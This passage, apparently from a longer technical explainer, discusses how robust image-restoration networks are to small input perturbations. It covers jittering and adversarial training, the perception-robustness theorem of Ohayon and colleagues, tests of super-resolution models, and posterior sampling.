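The trade-off exists only between those two values of a. Reducing a from 1 to 0.5 lowers both errors, and reducing it well below 0.35 raises both. One real model can also outperform another on both measures. In the knee tests by Genzel and colleagues, ItNet had the lowest error both with and without an attack.

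Whether robustness appears to conflict with accuracy also depends on the measure of robustness. With output shift, which is 0.5a here, the two would appear to conflict all the way down to a = 0.

### Training on attacked or noisy inputs

To lower the attacked error directly, adversarial training attacks the current network at each training step and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the attacked input. This multiplies the computation needed for training by roughly the number of attack steps. Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, study jittering, which Genzel and colleagues also used. Jittering adds fresh random noise w to the input during training and minimises the average of ‖f(y+w) − x‖². It takes less computation than adversarial training because it doesn't search for an attack.

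In the one-pixel example, jittering with noise of variance v leads to

a = 1/(2 + v)

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.93 gives a = 0.35, but too little or too much noise works less well. A standard deviation of 0.5, the same size as the attack, lowers a only to 0.44 and the attacked error only to 0.81. A standard deviation of 2 lowers a to 0.17, but the attacked error is 0.84, almost the same as without jittering, and the clean error rises to 0.72.

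Krainovic and colleagues prove a similar result for images that are mixtures of a limited number of patterns. The best linear denoiser against an attack keeps only those patterns and shrinks them all by the same factor. Jittering with the right amount of noise produces the same denoiser. If the image and the part of the noise that overlaps its patterns both have an average squared length of 1, and the attack has length ε below 1, their formula for the clean error of this denoiser becomes

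clean error = 1/(2 − ε²)

It rises from 0.50 without an attack to 0.57 at ε = 0.5 and 0.84 at ε = 0.9. Once ε reaches 1, the attack can cancel the image, and the best denoiser returns zero everywhere. Krainovic and colleagues found that a trained U-Net also did this when the perturbations were large enough.

They then trained U-Nets to denoise photographs, remove a known blur and reconstruct knee MRI scans at fourfold acceleration. For denoising, jittering made the network as robust as adversarial training did, with a lower clean error at the larger attack sizes. It also helped with deblurring and MRI, but not as much as adversarial training. The ordinary networks were more sensitive on these two tasks than on denoising. In their example pictures, the attack on the denoiser had 17% of the length of the image, while an attack with only 3% visibly disturbed the ordinary deblurring network.

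Jittering falls short in deblurring because blur weakens some patterns more than others. Suppose the degradation keeps one pattern at full strength and reduces another to a tenth, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If both patterns have a typical strength of 1, the linear restorer with the lowest clean error has a gain of 0.99 for the first pattern and 5 for the second. Jittering with a standard deviation of 0.32 reduces the second gain, which an attacker could exploit, from 5 to 0.83. But it also reduces the first gain to 0.90, which lowers accuracy on a pattern that gave an attacker little to exploit. Adversarial training can reduce the second gain with less effect on the first.

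Krainovic and colleagues tested many noise levels and chose one for each task and attack size. This may help explain why their results were more favourable than those of an earlier study they cite, which found that DeepWiener, a deblurring network trained with constant noise levels, was still sensitive to attacks. However, the attacks in that study had an L∞ budget instead of an L2 one.

They also conclude that the slight noise in real training data makes networks somewhat more robust. That benefit depends on the reference image not containing that noise, but Genzel and colleagues pointed out that in MRI it often does.

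Jittering has another drawback that squared error hardly measures. At larger perturbation sizes, networks trained with jittering tended to produce smoother images than adversarially trained networks, especially in deblurring.

### More realistic outputs

In the one-pixel example, the equivalent of smoothness is that the restored values are too close to the average. With a = 0.5, they have a standard deviation of 0.71, compared with 1 for the true values. With a = 1/√2, they have exactly the same distribution as X, so a set of restored values would be indistinguishable from a set of true ones.

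This realism raises the clean error from 0.50 to 0.59 and the attacked error from 0.845 to 1.143. The gain is still only 0.71, so the model shrinks every perturbation. A model can therefore produce realistic outputs without being sensitive to perturbations.

But these outputs do not fit their inputs the way true values do. The part the denoiser removes, y − f(y), is always 0.41 times the restored value, so the model fails the residual test described earlier.

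A stricter standard, which Ohayon and colleagues (2024) call joint perceptual quality, is how closely the distribution of the pairs (f(Y), Y) matches that of the pairs (X, Y). If the match is perfect, the outputs are realistic and consistent with their inputs.

No deterministic model can achieve a perfect match in the one-pixel example. For a given input y, the true value varies around y/2 with a standard deviation of 0.71, but the model always returns the same number. Plotted against y, the model's outputs therefore form a line, while the true values spread over an area.

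A line can still come close to filling an area if it zigzags tightly enough. The output needs an average slope of about 14 to go from 0.71 below y/2 to 0.71 above it while the input changes by 0.1. For a zigzag ten times as fine, the average slope is about 140.

Ohayon and colleagues trained small neural networks on the same example, using a GAN whose second network received pairs of inputs and outputs. The restorer learned a zigzag. When they added a penalty for output changes caused by small random changes to the input, the zigzag flattened and the distribution of the pairs moved further from the true one.

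### The perception-robustness theorem

Ohayon and colleagues prove that every deterministic model faces this conflict if the degradation loses information. Let W be the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of pairs. In its simplest form, this is the average distance that the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other, using the cheapest matching. For any upper limit on W, there are positive constants m₁ and m₂ such that every deterministic model below that limit has a Lipschitz constant of

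K ≥ m₁/√W − m₂

As W approaches zero, K must grow to infinity. The network's architecture and training method make no difference.

The proof finds two nearly identical inputs with very different outputs:

1. The degradation loses information, so some inputs y have two separate groups of possible true images. Both groups have a real chance of containing the true image, and any image in one is at least a distance β from any image in the other.
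2. Match the true pairs with the model's pairs at the lowest total cost. If W is small, few of the true pairs can have a distant match. All but a small share have one within t·√W, where t is a fixed number.
3. For some y, therefore, a true pair from each group has a close match. Call the matches (f(y₁), y₁) and (f(y₂), y₂).
4. Both y₁ and y₂ are close to y, so they are close to each other. But f(y₁) is close to an image in the first group and f(y₂) to one in the second, so the outputs are almost β apart.

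If β is 1 and every match is within 0.01, the inputs are at most 0.02 apart and the outputs at least 0.98 apart, so the gain is at least 0.98/0.02 = 49.

The theorem gives no number for any particular network, because m₁ and m₂ depend on the images and the degradation, and nobody knows their values for photographs. It also guarantees only that one such pair of inputs exists. A model could be unstable for only a few rare inputs, so testing is needed to find out whether typical inputs are affected.

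### The test on super-resolution models

Ohayon and colleagues tested 14 published networks that enlarge images fourfold, including ESRGAN, RRDB, BSRNet and two versions of SwinIR. They used the 100 DIV2K test photographs, degraded in three ways: bicubic shrinking and two methods from competitions on realistic image damage.

They attacked each input with a budget of one grey level per pixel, calculated the gain, and averaged it over the photographs. The small budget kept the attacked inputs close to ordinary ones, and averaging prevented a single unstable photograph from dominating the result.

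Joint FID, a modified version of FID, estimates joint perceptual quality. The photographs were cut into 46,500 pairs of patches, each with a low-resolution patch and the matching high-resolution one. The Inception network turned each patch into a list of 2,048 features, and the two lists for each pair were joined. Joint FID compares the joined lists for true images with those for restored images.

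For all three degradations, networks with a lower joint FID had a higher average gain. This agrees with the theorem and suggests that the sensitivity affects many ordinary inputs. But Ohayon and colleagues show the networks that lay too far from the trade-off only in an appendix, not in the main plots.

Those networks do not contradict the theorem, which only sets a minimum gain, so a network can be both unrealistic and sensitive. But leaving them out makes the relationship look stronger. Even if the two scores of 14 networks were random and unrelated, keeping only the networks that no other network beat on both scores would leave a group in which a lower joint FID always came with a higher gain. Removing the networks furthest from the trade-off has a similar effect. The absence of any network with both a low joint FID and a low gain would be more informative, although 14 networks cannot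 show that such a network is impossible.

The published gains are also ambiguous because the networks enlarge the image. Ohayon and colleagues define gain as the ratio of the plain L2 lengths of the output and input changes, but describe a gain of K as changing the output by K grey levels for each grey level of input. These measures differ for fourfold enlargement, where the L2 gain is four times the per-pixel gain, as it was for EDSR. If the published values use plain L2 lengths, a gain of 40 means that the output changes by 10 grey levels for each grey level of input. The networks can still be compared with each other, because they all enlarge by the same factor.

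Joint FID is a proxy for W, since it compares features of patches and treats them as normally distributed. Ohayon and colleagues also found the trade-off when they replaced FID with joint versions of precision and recall. Precision is the share of outputs that fall among the real images, and recall is the share of real images that fall among the outputs. A joint version of KID, a distance related to FID, agreed with these results, but it reflected only realism, so its agreement is not evidence about consistency.

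### What the theorem leaves open

Degradation loses information in almost all restoration tasks, but the amount lost affects how much robustness better restoration sacrifices. If the noise in the one-pixel example has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the true value for a given input varies by only about 0.1 around its average. The zigzag then has to cover a range of about 0.2 instead of 1.4, so its slope can be one seventh as steep at the same spacing. A realistic denoiser for light noise may therefore need much less sensitivity than a network that has to fill in most of the pixels.

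A large output shift is also less worrying if the new output is another valid restoration, as the theorem suggests it would be for a realistic and consistent model. Ohayon and colleagues used this to get varied restorations from GFPGAN, a face restorer. Starting from one restored face, they searched for an input change of at most 8 grey levels that moved the output as far as possible from that face. They then searched for another that moved it far from both earlier faces, and so on until they had five. The results differed in features such as hair texture and apparent gender, yet all seemed to fit the blurry input.

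A deterministic model can therefore give some idea of the uncertainty in its own restorations. The demonstration is only visual, and the search looks for extremes, so the five faces do not show how likely each version is. The same sensitivity is a weakness for someone who needs one dependable answer. In the related attack that made faces look older, the average predicted age rose by 6.5 years for GFPGAN and 3.9 years for the blurrier RRDB.

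### Random sampling

A posterior sampler returns a random choice from the true values that could have produced the input, in proportion to how likely they are. In the one-pixel example, it is

f(y) = y/2 + R

where R is a new random number with a standard deviation of 0.71 each time. The pairs of outputs and inputs now have exactly the right distribution. With R held fixed, the gain is only 0.5, less than the 0.71 of the deterministic model with realistic outputs.

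The sampler loses accuracy instead. Its clean error is 1.0, twice the minimum, and its attacked error is 1.46 if the attacker knows R. It therefore does badly when measured by attacked error, although it does well by output shift. The deterministic model with a = 1/√2 has a lower clean error than the sampler except on the 1.6% of inputs beyond about ±3.4.

Ohayon and colleagues (2022) prove that, when the degradation adds no randomness, only a posterior sampler can be both perfectly realistic and perfectly consistent. They also suggest that GAN-trained networks such as ESRGAN are vulnerable because they have to produce realistic variety without randomness, not because of GAN training itself.

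They tested this with networks that fill in missing parts of faces. A penalty on sensitivity made the deterministic network's faces less realistic but hardly affected the realism of faces from the network with a random input. Without the penalty, the second network's restorations barely depended on its random input. The penalty kept it from using tiny differences between photographs to produce variety, so it had to use the random input instead, and its restorations of the same photograph became more varied.

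A random input therefore helps only if the network uses it and its value varies between runs. If a program always runs the sampler with the same R, the sampler becomes a deterministic model again. In the one-pixel example, its outputs then have a standard deviation of 0.71 and are no longer realistic as a group.

Researchers can measure a sampler's robustness by fixing the random numbers and measuring how far one output moves, or by comparing the whole distribution of outputs before and after the attack. The second method can miss jumps in individual outputs. Suppose a sampler takes an input y and a random number R, and returns y/2 + R when y is negative and y/2 − R when y is positive. If R and −R are equally likely, the distribution of outputs changes smoothly with y. But with R fixed at 1, the output jumps by 2 when y crosses zero. If every output moves only a little when the random numbers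 are fixed, however, the distribution also moves only a little.

*Conditional Generative Models are Provably Robust* (Altekrüger, Hagemann and Steidl, 2023) gives a guarantee of the second kind. Under fairly mild conditions, which normally distributed noise satisfies, the true posterior distribution changes by at most a constant times the change in the input. Choosing the single most likely image instead can be unstable. If the plausible images form two separate groups, a tiny change in the input can make the other group slightly more likely, and the chosen image then jumps to that group.

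They then prove that a well-trained generative model stays close to the true posterior for individual inputs as well as on average. If the average distance over all inputs is at most η, the distance at one input is at most

C·η^(1/(n+1))

where n is the number of values in the input. This is very weak for images. With only nine input values, halving the guaranteed distance requires an average distance 1,024 times smaller. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, it would have to be 2³⁰⁷³ times smaller.

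The constant C also grows as inputs of that kind become rarer, so the guarantee is weak for unfamiliar damage. And it depends on a limit on how fast the generative model's output can change with its input, which is what a robustness test is supposed to measure.

Measurements of recent models are mixed. Hotegni and colleagues ran their LipsFlower test with the random numbers held fixed. Three networks that restore faces directly, including GFPGAN, had mean gains of 1.77 to 3.01. Three models that start from random noise and use the photograph as a guide, including DiffBIR, had lower mean gains of 0.23 to 0.90. One would expect this if random sampling removed the need for sensitivity.

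But ELIR, the most sensitive model in the test, also uses random noise, which it adds to a preliminary estimate of the face. OSDFace, a one-step diffusion model, also had a higher mean gain than GFPGAN. The models differ in training and quality as well, and the weak attack makes the low gains uncertain. Models with random inputs can also lose quality when they are made more robust, since both versions of LipsFlower restored undisturbed faces less well than the models they were based on.

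Even an exact posterior sampler can handle some disturbances badly. *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) finds that diffusion samplers are stable under measurement noise in linear problems but vulnerable to outliers, which are measurements that are far too large or small. The sampler in the one-pixel example has the same weakness. If a faulty sensor reports y = 20, the sampler returns values around 10, although true values above 4 almost never occur. Its gain is still only 0.5, so a test with small perturbations would not reveal the problem. The paper proposes a modified guidance step for existing diffusion samplers, which reduced the damage from outliers in its experiments and remained competitive when there were none.
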